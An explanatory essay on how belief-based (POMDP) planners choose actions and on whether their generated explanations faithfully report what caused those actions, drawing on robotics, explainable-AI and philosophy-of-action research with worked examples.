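# Are a belief-based planner's stated reasons the ones that chose its action?

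## How does a belief-based planner choose an action?

A belief-based planner is a program that chooses actions for a robot, a vehicle or a software agent when it cannot observe all the relevant facts. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the hidden facts, uses those probabilities to calculate the expected result of every available action, and picks the action with the best expected result. Engineers can also make the planner produce sentences about its choices, such as "I waited because I was not sure the road was blocked". A listener cannot tell from the wording whether such a sentence names what selected the action or merely fits the action afterwards. Telling the difference requires knowing what happens in the planner between the sensor reading and the action.

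The standard model of this kind of choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström (1965) described the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot navigating a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not yet know which. Sometimes it is good enough to act on the most likely location, but at other times the robot does better to go and read a sign on the wall.

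Many kinds of robots face that trade-off between doing the task and gathering information. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the example of a driverless car that slows down at a junction without traffic signals to learn what pedestrians and other vehicles are about to do, and so gets through faster overall. Similarly, a robot arm may use its first few pushes on an oddly shaped object to find its centre of mass.

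### A robot and a corridor

Suppose a robot has to reach a room on the far side of a building. A short corridor gets it there in 10 seconds if the corridor is clear. If the corridor is blocked, the robot has to back out and go the long way round, and the whole trip takes 30 seconds. Going the long way from the start takes 18 seconds either way. The robot can also walk to the corner first and look, which takes 1 second and shows whether the corridor is clear.

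To write this down as a POMDP, an engineer lists the possible states (clear, blocked), the actions (short, long, look) and the observations that the sensors can return. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. An observation model gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A cost function assigns a cost to each action in each state. Most of the literature maximises rewards instead, which is equivalent because a reward is a negative cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the planner receives sensor readings and never the state itself. The full definition adds a discount factor γ, which makes later costs count for less than earlier ones, but the corridor trip is short enough to leave γ at 1.

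### The belief and its update

The planner cannot observe the state directly, so it uses a belief state, or belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything the robot has done and observed. A belief here is a row of numbers in memory, and the term implies nothing about a mind. In the corridor example, the belief needs only one number, the probability p that the corridor is blocked.

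Kaelbling and colleagues reject storing only the most probable state, because the planner would then have no record of how uncertain that guess was, and so no basis for deciding to ask for directions or read a map. The full distribution is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the planner has computed it correctly, no further detail from the past would add anything about the present state, so the robot doesn't need to keep its history.

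Each new reading changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, a for the action just taken, o for the observation that followed, and b′(s′) for the new probability of state s′. Then

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over s is the predicted probability of s′ after the action, before the reading came in. The factor in front of it is the probability of the reading if the state is s′. The divisor is the overall probability of that reading, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

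Say the robot starts with no idea, so p = 0.5, and its camera, which is right 70% of the time, returns "clear" from a distance. The corridor does not change while the robot takes the picture, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone. A blocked corridor would produce the reading "clear" with probability 0.3, and a clear one with probability 0.7. The new probability of a blockage is

p = (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3

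A second "clear", if the camera's errors are independent, would bring p down to about 0.16, and a third to about 0.07.

### From the belief to the action

For each action the planner now computes an action value: the expected total cost of taking that action and then continuing by its policy, which is the rule that assigns an action to each belief. In symbols, with C(b, a) for the expected immediate cost and b′ for the belief that would follow observation o,

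Q(b, a) = C(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

where V(b′) is the lowest action value available at b′. The best policy picks, at every belief, the action with the smallest Q. Lauri and colleagues give the same equations in terms of rewards. The definition is circular on purpose, since the value of acting now depends on how well the robot will be able to act next, and a planner unrolls the circle step by step into the future. For large problems it usually has to estimate these values from sampled simulations.

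The corridor problem can be solved by hand. Going straight in has a value of 10 with probability 1 − p and 30 with probability p, so its expected value is 10 + 20p. The long way has a value of 18. Looking adds 1, after which the robot knows whether the corridor is clear and takes it (10) if it is and the long way (18) if not. The expected value of looking is therefore 1 + 10(1 − p) + 18p, or 11 + 8p. With p at 0.3, the values of going straight in, taking the long way and looking are 16, 18 and 13.4. The robot picks the lowest, so it goes to the corner and looks.

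| Probability of blockage, p | Short corridor | Long way | Look first | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 18 | 11.4 | short corridor |
| 0.3 | 16 | 18 | 13.4 | look first |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 15 | look first |
| 0.9 | 28 | 18 | 18.2 | long way |

The choice switches where the two best actions have equal value. Below p = 1/12, or about 0.083, the robot goes straight in. From there up to p = 0.875 it looks first, and above that it takes the long way without looking. So it would have gone straight into the corridor after the three "clear" readings in a row, but not after only two. Kaelbling and colleagues show that every POMDP with a fixed number of steps has this structure. The value of any one plan is a straight line over the beliefs (or a flat surface, with more states), so the beliefs divide into regions with one best plan in each.

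The planner compares looking with the two routes on the same scale and picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this an important feature because every action both changes the world and brings in information. A robot that drives forward and crashes, for example, also learns that it was in a dead end. We can still calculate afterwards what the information was worth. If the robot were told the state of the corridor without having to look, its expected cost at p = 0.3 would be 12.4, against 16 for the better of the two routes taken blind. The difference, 3.6, is the value of information, and it exceeds the cost of looking, which is 1. Some planners don't give looking full credit for this value. Lauri and colleagues describe a common shortcut that needs little computation and assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action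 is.

The choice of action also depends on how accurate the agent's observations are. In the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their worked example, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the door with the tiger scores −100, and listening scores −1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly only 85% of the time. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best in the long run by listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, with the same scores and starting belief, the required lead rises to five.

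### The same choice on real maps

Roboticists have studied the corridor choice on whole maps as the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which any road may be blocked and the traveller finds out only on reaching it. In *Canadian Traveler Problem with Remote Sensing*, Bnaya, Felner and Shimony let the traveller check a distant road, and one of their rules is the comparison just made: check when the value of information exceeds the cost of checking. In *A Fresh Look at Sensor-Based Navigation*, Bnaya, Felner and colleagues give an example with even odds of a blockage. The trip costs 16 if the road is clear, 20 by the detour, and 28 if the traveller tries the road and finds it blocked. Checking costs 2. The average total is 20 with the check and 22 without it, so the traveller checks. But both routes start along the same stretch of road, and checking from the junction where they split costs only 1.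 Waiting until then saves another unit, because neither answer would change the traveller's next move before the junction.

In some terrain, a robot has to climb to see the routes around it. Lee and Ornik (2026), in *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility*, tested planners on a grid of narrow passages between plateaus. Stepping up onto a plateau carries three times the penalty of an ordinary move but shows the robot every passage around it. Over 128 runs, a planner that always followed the shortest apparent route had an average total penalty of 43.75, compared with 36 for their own planner, which also values what the robot would see from a plateau.

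The obstacle may also move by itself. In *OSCAR*, Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a robot in a university atrium where people, chairs, bins and tubes got in its way. For each kind of obstacle, their system learns a curve giving the probability that it will still be there after a given number of seconds. The planner uses the curve to choose how long to wait before turning back, minimising the expected time to the goal. In simulation, its times were within 1% of those of a planner given the true probabilities. Though not a full POMDP solver, the system also uses probabilities over something the robot cannot see to compare the expected results of its options. An agent can also get information from an adviser instead of a sensor. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) give their agent an "ask" action, which carries a penalty and returns a suggestion from an adviser whose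 reliability the agent has to infer as it goes along.

### What a reason could refer to

The computation that turned the robot towards the corner contained a belief, a model of outcomes, four costs and a comparison. The belief was p = 0.3, derived from an even prior and one camera reading. In the model, the camera is right 70% of the time and a look from the corner settles the question. The costs were 10, 30, 18 and 1, and looking had the lowest expected cost, at 13.4 against 16 and 18. A stated reason could refer to any of these. "The camera is unreliable", "a blocked corridor has a high cost" and "looking has a low cost" each refer to a different number in the calculation.

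Some planners choose actions without consulting a belief. Lee and Ornik's planner has no probability of blockage. It gives each route a bonus for the useful passages that come into view, multiplied by a weight that the user sets by hand. It too would send a robot up to a vantage point, but the choice would rest on the bonus, with no belief for "I was unsure" to refer to. Kaelbling and colleagues show that one can sometimes solve a POMDP in advance and reduce the policy to a small diagram. An agent that follows the diagram for the tiger problem keeps track of its place in it, which amounts to counting how far one side is ahead. It acts exactly as the full planner would. Engineers used the probabilities and action values to compute the policy, but the agent does not consult them when it acts.

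Even the word "unsure" needs a definition. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked people to watch a player hunt for keys in a maze and rate sentences about what the player believed, then fitted a probability threshold to each expression. A player counts as "uncertain" between two possibilities when it gives each of them less than 0.70, and as "believing" something from 0.75 upwards. These thresholds come from one game and shouldn't be treated as general rules of English, but they fit the corridor example awkwardly. At p = 0.3 the robot gives "clear" a probability of exactly 0.70, which is on the edge of being uncertain. At p = 0.2 it would count as believing that the corridor was clear, but it would still go and look, at an expected cost of 12.6 against 14 for going straight in.

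Suppose the robot returns from the corner and produces the sentence "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked". The part after "because" is a claim about p, and once "unsure" is defined, anyone with access to the planner's memory can check it. The word "because" adds the claim that this uncertainty was the reason the robot looked, and we still need to establish what would make that true.

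## What makes a stated reason faithful?

A programmer could have a robot play the recorded sentence "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked" at every corner, without consulting its planner. Most listeners would accept it, because uncertainty is the usual reason for looking round a corner. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what produced the choice. The recorded sentence would always be plausible, but it would match the planner's reason only by chance.

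### Plausible and faithful explanations

Later papers often take this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It is rewarded for producing text that a person might have written, and nothing ties that text to the decision. They also describe a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, they suggest, may be the worst case here.

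Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, since people who can't see the process can only rate plausibility. Measuring whether an explanation helps its users doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users judge whether an answer is right, even though they have nothing to do with how the program reached it.

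Later work has kept the distinction, but researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a training method that made models more robust to misleading shortcuts but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations, so good behaviour doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can't observe a language model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect tests, whose results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no test and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this approach and adds that a check is worthless unless it could have refuted the explanation.

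A belief-based planner is easier to check than a language model because an engineer can read a belief such as p = 0.3 in its memory, change the number and run the planner again. But "reflects the reasoning process" is still too vague to test, so it helps to divide it into three requirements.

### Accurate report, difference-making and process match

First, the stated reason must be accurate, so whatever it implies about the belief or the model must match what the planner recorded. When the robot goes to the corner at p = 0.3, "I looked because there was a 30% chance that the corridor was blocked" is accurate, but "I looked because the corridor was probably blocked" is not, since the planner gave a clear corridor a probability of 0.7. The 30% sentence is accurate even if the corridor was clear all along, because the reason only has to match the planner's record.

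An accurate statement about a factor explains an action only if the factor was also difference-making, meaning that the action would have been different had the factor been different. The planner's uncertainty about the corridor meets this condition. Had the planner been certain that the corridor was clear, it would have sent the robot straight in, and had it been certain of a blockage, it would have sent the robot the long way.

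Now suppose the planner also keeps a probability that somebody is in the destination room. This probability is 0.5, so the planner is even less certain about the room than about the corridor. "I looked because I was unsure whether the room was occupied" is accurate about the uncertainty, but that uncertainty played no part in the choice. None of the costs depends on this probability, so it doesn't affect any of the three action values. An engineer could set it to any number and the robot would still go to the corner.

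An unfaithful reason is harder to spot when it describes a real event that changed the belief, as in "I looked because the camera reported a clear corridor." The camera's reading of "clear" lowered p from 0.5 to 0.3, but it made no difference to the action. The robot would have looked without the reading. If the camera had reported "blocked", p would have risen to 0.7, and looking would still have been the best action, at 16.6 against 18 for the long way and 24 for going straight in.

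Whether a factor makes a difference also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the robot's action, but lowering it to 0.05 makes the robot go straight in. Formal definitions of cause specify which alternatives count and cover cases where either of two factors would have been enough on its own.

The remaining requirement is process match, which means that the planner's computation used the stated factor in the way the sentence implies. Suppose a second robot follows a stored rule, "look if p is between 0.083 and 0.875", whose switching points its engineers worked out in advance. Both robots have p at 0.3, and changing p changes their actions in exactly the same way. Both also produce the sentence "I looked because, with a 30% chance of a blockage, looking had a lower expected cost than either route". The sentence meets the requirement for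 the robot with the planner, which compared an expected cost of 13.4 with 16 and 18, but not for the robot with the stored rule, which compared p with two fixed numbers and calculated no costs.

If somebody parks a trolley near the corner and looking now takes 5 seconds instead of 1, the planner's value for looking rises to 17.4 and the robot goes straight in. The robot with the stored rule keeps looking until an engineer corrects the rule. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way. Such a test would penalize an explanation method for explaining these two robots differently, although both explanations would be correct.

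### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers had made a similar distinction for human action long before anyone tested explanations of software. In the early 1960s many of them thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) overturned that consensus.

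Davidson starts from the fact that people often have more reasons for an action than the ones they act on. Suppose a man walks to the harbour, where a friend works and a parcel is waiting for him. Either errand would make the walk sensible, but he may have gone only for the parcel. On Davidson's account, the parcel is then his reason because it caused him to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* attributes to him the argument that explanation by reasons is causal because nothing else accounts for the difference between the many reasons we have and the one we acted on.

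Davidson holds that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action is of that kind. A planner's cost function and belief are rough counterparts of these. Suppose a robot with a low battery goes to a corner where there is a charging dock. The dock and the low battery give it a good reason to be there. But if its cost function has no term for the battery, the robot did not go there for that reason, and "I went to the corner because my battery was low" is a false explanation of its choice, even though the battery was low.

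### How well people report their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often not the best authorities on which of their reasons they acted on. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

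People also cited factors that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it thought it had added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements using general theories about what influences what. Their best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read a job application and judged the applicant. They then estimated how much each of several facts, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had affected their judgements. Other participants never saw the application and guessed how such facts would affect somebody's judgements. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77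 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about judgements of intelligence, where common beliefs about the influences are right. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had almost no correlation with the true effects, or a mildly negative one.

Nisbett and Wilson would credit people with access to their own reasons only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. This standard is useful for robots too. Anyone who hears that a robot stopped at a corner can guess that it was unsure of the way ahead, and will often be right. So when an explanation program correctly gives the same reason, that is weak evidence that the program consulted the planner.

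The 1977 results have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that position in the stocking study was a cause acting on the shoppers' decision process, and that failing to notice such a cause doesn't show that they misdescribed the process itself.

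The most substantial reply is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than that person did.

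People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that between 35% and 47% identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. In the terms used for the planner, they were better at naming what made a difference than at describing the process. Unlike the 1977 shoppers, they were instructed at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

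Experiments on "choice blindness" ask people to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in at most 26% when later reports were included. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features found only in the face they had rejected.

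Moore and Haggard (2006), in *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More'*, replied that little depends on such a choice, and that people who suspected a swap might not have wanted to tell the experimenter. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) supports the second point. In its first experiment, researchers swapped photographs on a computer eight times for each of 41 participants. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at once, but correctly picked out 84% after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, which suggests they had noticed them.

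That is a serious objection to the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but it matters less for faithful explanation. Of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, eight admitted afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. A person can evidently give a fluent reason for a choice they know was not theirs, so fluency is poor evidence of faithfulness whether or not the speaker noticed the swap.

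### Asking for a justification

All of this assumes that someone who asks why an agent acted wants to know what caused the action. Some philosophers disagree. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we explain an action when we show how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent. The causal view remains dominant. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer made it harder to see where the agent's own reasons belong in an explanation, and offers an alternative meant to give them their proper role.

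This view is appealing because it matches the kind of explanation people want. If someone asks why you took an umbrella, "the sky was dark" is a better answer than a complete record of your brain activity. Similarly, a passenger who asks why a robot taxi slowed down has no use for a log of its multiplications. The passenger wants an explanation at the level of content, based on what the planner took to be likely and what it was trying to avoid.

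The choice between justification and mechanism is less stark for a belief-based planner than for a person, because the planner computes its action from beliefs and costs. "There was a 30% chance of a blockage, and looking had the lowest expected cost" justifies the action and also describes the computation. Process match therefore only requires the stated reason to match the quantities that the planner compared, not the order in which the processor added them up. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly requires that text accompanying another model's output present factors as decisive only if they were decisive in that model's decision logic, regardless of what happened inside the program that wrote the text.

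Still, a good justification can omit what determined the choice. Large planners estimate the value of each action from simulations. Suppose a planner simulates only five trips, each with a 30% chance of a blockage, and tries every action on the same five. About one time in six, none of the five has a blockage, so going straight in appears to cost 10 and looking 11, and the robot goes straight in. "I went in because the corridor was probably clear" is a sensible justification and accurate about the belief. But with the same belief and costs, the planner would usually have sent the robot to look. An explanation that mentions only beliefs and costs leaves out the effect of the sample on the choice.

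Ties are another case. When p is exactly 1/12, looking and going straight in have the same expected cost, and a simple program picks whichever action comes first in its list. Position decides the robot's choice, much as it did for the shoppers choosing stockings. "Looking had the lowest expected cost" is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot looked, because it was equally true of going straight in.

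### What an explanation can leave out

A full account of even the corridor choice would have to include the prior, the camera's error rate, four costs and three action values, and real planners have far more. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation approximates the reasoning process and so loses information by definition. "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked" leaves out that looking takes only a second, but most listeners would assume that looking is quick and so lose nothing by the omission.

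Suppose instead that the building's owner wants photographs taken from the corner, and an engineer gives the robot a half-second credit for each one. With p at 0.05, the expected time is 11 seconds for going straight in and 11.4 for looking. The credit lowers the figure for looking to 10.9, so the robot goes to the corner and produces the sentence "I looked because there was a 5% chance that the corridor was blocked".

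The sentence meets all three requirements. The planner recorded 5%, a probability of zero would have sent the robot straight in, and the planner used the probability to compare expected costs. But the robot would also have gone straight in without the credit for photographs. A listener who doesn't know about the photographs will conclude that a 5% risk is enough to make the robot stop and look, and will expect it to do the same when nobody wants photographs.

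The three requirements apply to what a sentence states, but faithfulness also depends on what it leaves out. A reasonable rule is that an omission is unfaithful when the missing factor made a difference to the action and a listener relying on the explanation would predict the wrong action without it. The same sentence can therefore be adequate for one listener and misleading for another. How much detail is enough also depends on the stakes, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* accepts coarse explanations where little is at risk.

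To find this kind of omission, somebody would have to rerun the planner without the credit for photographs and see the robot go straight in. Checking the sentence alone would miss it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses a method that splits an explanation into single claims and verifies each one. That method would catch "the corridor was probably blocked" at p = 0.3, but it would miss the omission in the 5% sentence because every claim in that sentence is true.

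## How are sentences produced from a belief state?

The simplest way to produce explanations from a planner is to write the sentences in advance and leave blanks for the numbers. "I looked because there was a ... chance that the corridor was blocked" needs one figure, which a program can copy from the belief when the robot acts. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, developed templates of this kind for POMDPs and tested them on people. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, they report that, as far as they knew, nobody had generated explanations from POMDPs automatically before.

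*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another approach, in which researchers collect explanations that people give for an agent's actions and train a second program to produce similar ones. The results may sound natural, but their content comes from what people said about the agent, whereas a template takes its content from the planner itself.

### Six templates for one planner

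In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a robot and a human teammate search a foreign town. The robot scans each building with a chemical-weapons sensor, a camera that can detect gunmen and a microphone, then declares the building safe or dangerous. The teammate decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal, and the team then has to search the whole town again. The planner's reward function adds points for searched buildings and the teammate's health, and deducts points for time.

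Each part of the POMDP has its own kind of sentence:

| Part of the POMDP | Example | What the program looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | the declaration that the planner chose |
| State | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | the belief that the building is safe |
| Transition model | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (without gear) | the belief, combined with the chance of injury in each state |
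| Observation | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | the latest sensor reading |
| Observation model | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | the error rate in the planner's model of its camera |
| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | whether the expected reward for that goal is positive or negative |

A state in this POMDP includes where the robot is, whether the building is safe and how healthy the teammate is. To fill the blank in the confidence sentence, the program adds the probabilities of all states in which the robot is at the doctor's office and the office is safe. If they total 0.67, the program writes "67%". The sentence reports safety because an engineer wrote that into the template.

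For the injury sentence, the program multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that an unprotected teammate would be hurt in it, then adds the results. If dangerous buildings always cause injury and safe ones never do, the total is 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 1 = 0.33. Both sentences come from the same number in the belief, though a listener might think the robot has two pieces of evidence.

The sentence about image processing describes the planner's model of its camera, so it stays the same from building to building. If the real camera is worse than the model assumes, the sentence is still an accurate report of what the planner used. The reward sentence is cruder, because the program calculates a separate expected reward for each goal and then picks one of two ready-made sentences, depending on whether the result is positive or negative. The words "a little" are part of the ready-made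 text, so they would appear whether the gear took ten seconds or ten minutes.

The action sentence can mislead because it presents a decision as a belief. Suppose starting again takes 20 minutes and using the gear takes one. The planner should recommend the gear whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. At 10%, it declares the building dangerous, and the template produces "I think the place is dangerous", even though the probability of "safe" in the belief state is 90%. Adding the confidence sentence would give "I am 10% confident about this assessment". That figure is correct, but most people would wonder why the robot made the assessment.

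### What the explanations did for people

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online and gave each of them one of eight versions of the robot for three missions of eight buildings each. Half of the versions were always right, and the other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) report in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* that these low-ability robots were 80% accurate. They also report that the sensor readings followed a fixed script, so differences in outcome between people with the same robot came from their own decisions.

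The study paired each ability level with four kinds of message, all of which stated the robot's decision. One gave only the decision, one added readings from the chemical sensor and the camera, one added readings from those two and the microphone, and one added only a confidence figure. The analysis covers the 202 people who gave complete data.

| Explanation | Missions completed, all robots | Missions completed, low-ability robot | Correct decisions, low-ability robot | Self-rated understanding (1–7), low-ability robot |
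|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 52.2% | 71.9% | 3.66 |
| Two sensor readings | 58.9% | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Three sensor readings | 92.3% | 93.7% | 87.0% | 5.71 |
| Confidence figure | 96.0% | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.51 |

The explanations had no significant effect on trust, understanding, correct decisions or mission success when the robot was always right, but the choice of explanation mattered a great deal when the robot was faulty. Two sensor readings didn't help, because a camera that misses gunmen reports "no gunmen" in both safe and dangerous buildings. Even people who had worked out that the camera was broken didn't know whether to put on the gear. The microphone gave separate evidence, since it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera detected nobody.

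The confidence figure also helped, because the robot's wrong declarations came with lower figures. When the broken camera disagreed with the other sensors, the conflicting readings made the robot less certain. People could learn a rule such as "ignore the robot below 75%" without knowing anything about cameras.

Some features of the study make the exact sizes of these effects uncertain. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence versions in a second round, after the two-sensor version failed to improve results. They also cut a recommendation about the gear from the messages. All 18 people with incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. Still, these features alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 43% and 97%.

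Wang and colleagues were more worried about the last column of the table. People who saw only a confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw three sensor readings. But the figure "did not reveal any of the robot's inner workings", and nobody could have used it to find out that the camera needed repair. The researchers measured understanding by asking participants to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", and did not test what participants knew.

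Such ratings may be unreliable. Participants also reported understanding the always-correct robot better than the faulty one, by 5.98 to 4.70, although both made decisions in the same way. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after allowing for the version they had worked with. They did not analyse the ratings of understanding, but people whose mission went well may easily feel that they understood the robot.

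### Accurate sentences that explain little

Unless its wording is misleading, a template guarantees an accurate report, because the number in the sentence is the number in the planner's memory. This is an advantage over a recorded sentence or an imitation of human explanations. Templates help much less with the other two requirements.

Suppose the planner that recommends gear above a 5% chance of danger produces "I think the place is dangerous. I am 78% confident about this assessment." The figure is accurate, but the robot would have given the same warning at 50% or 10%, because the likelihood of danger mattered only by being above 5%. The template includes neither that threshold nor the costs that produced it, so the listener will probably conclude that the robot gave the warning because danger was likely. The program never reruns the planner with another figure to see whether the warning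 changes.

Lists of sensor readings have the same weakness. If the chemical sensor detects a nerve agent, that reading alone may determine the action, but the message still includes an empty camera image and a friendly conversation. All three readings are true, and the listener has to guess which one led to the action.

None of these template sentences contains the word "because". The robot announces a decision and then adds a fact, which the listener takes to be the reason. Each sentence is therefore hard to fault on its own, but that doesn't help the listener much, since people ask for an explanation to learn the reason.

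The sentences partly satisfy process match. This robot makes a new plan from its current belief, so the probabilities in the sentences do enter the calculation. But the planner chose by comparing two declarations, and the templates describe only the one it chose. "The protective gear will slow you down a little" states a disadvantage of the robot's recommendation. To see why the robot still recommended the gear, the listener would need the expected result of going in without it, on the same scale.

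Templates of this kind also require a planner that has a belief state. Gurney and colleagues describe a later robot for the same task that learned by trial and error and had no POMDP. It built a decision tree to represent its policy and explained each recommendation by the path through the tree, so the accuracy of its explanations depended on how well the tree matched the policy.

### A display for a driverless car

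In *Explainability of Autonomous Vehicle Decision Making*, a patent application by Nissan, NASA and the University of Massachusetts, Wray, Bentahar and colleagues (2021) propose explanations that do use the word "because". Patent Leaderboard's *Julius S. Gyorfi*, a list of one inventor's patents, shows that the US patent office granted it in February 2023. The inventors describe a driverless car that divides each traffic scene into small problems and can use a separate POMDP for each, such as one for a vehicle coming from the left and another for a pedestrian at the crossing. Engineers solve the POMDPs in advance, so on the road the car looks up actions in stored policies.

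Each POMDP tracks a few state factors. At a junction, these include the positions of the two vehicles, how long each has waited and which has priority. Another factor, "blocking", is yes or no and records whether their paths cross. Each POMDP recommends an action, such as stop, edge forward or go, and a program called the executor picks one of the recommended actions, for example by always choosing the safest.

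Another program then composes the explanation:

1. It finds the POMDPs that recommended the chosen action.
2. It ranks them by importance, so that one concerning children or a school zone comes before the others, and keeps the top one.
3. Within that POMDP, it selects the state factor about which the car was most certain or least certain. In one variant, it takes the factor at the top or bottom of a fixed priority list.
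4. It fills in a template with the action, the degree of certainty, the factor and the traffic situation.

In one example, the message is that the car stopped because it is "uncertain if the vehicle on the left is blocking". The car's screen shows the same message as a map. A shaded box covers the vehicle on the left, an arrow shows its predicted path, a question mark on the arrow stands for the uncertainty, and red icons at the car's own brake lights show that it has stopped. The symbols are less precise than the sentence. The inventors explain the question mark in one passage as doubt about which way the other vehicle will go, and in another as doubt about whether the vehicle exists. A passenger would look out of the window for different things in each case.

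Such a display can be useful even when the car is wrong. In one of the inventors' examples, a faulty sensor makes the car stop for a supposed pedestrian behind a tree. An explanation that names uncertainty about a pedestrian accurately reports the car's belief. An engineer can use it to see where to look for the fault, and a passenger who can see that nobody is there could tell the car.

Wray and colleagues describe the displayed factor as the "major influencer" of the decision, but the selection steps measure certainty and importance, which are not the same as influence. Suppose the POMDP for a junction gives a 30% chance that the other vehicle is blocking and a 50% chance that it has priority, and the stored policy is to stop whenever the chance of blocking is above 10%, whoever has priority. If the program picks the least certain factor, it will display uncertainty about priority as the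 reason for stopping. But the car would have stopped even if priority had been certain. A fixed list with "blocking" at the top would give the right reason here, but the wrong one when the car stops because it has reached a stop line.

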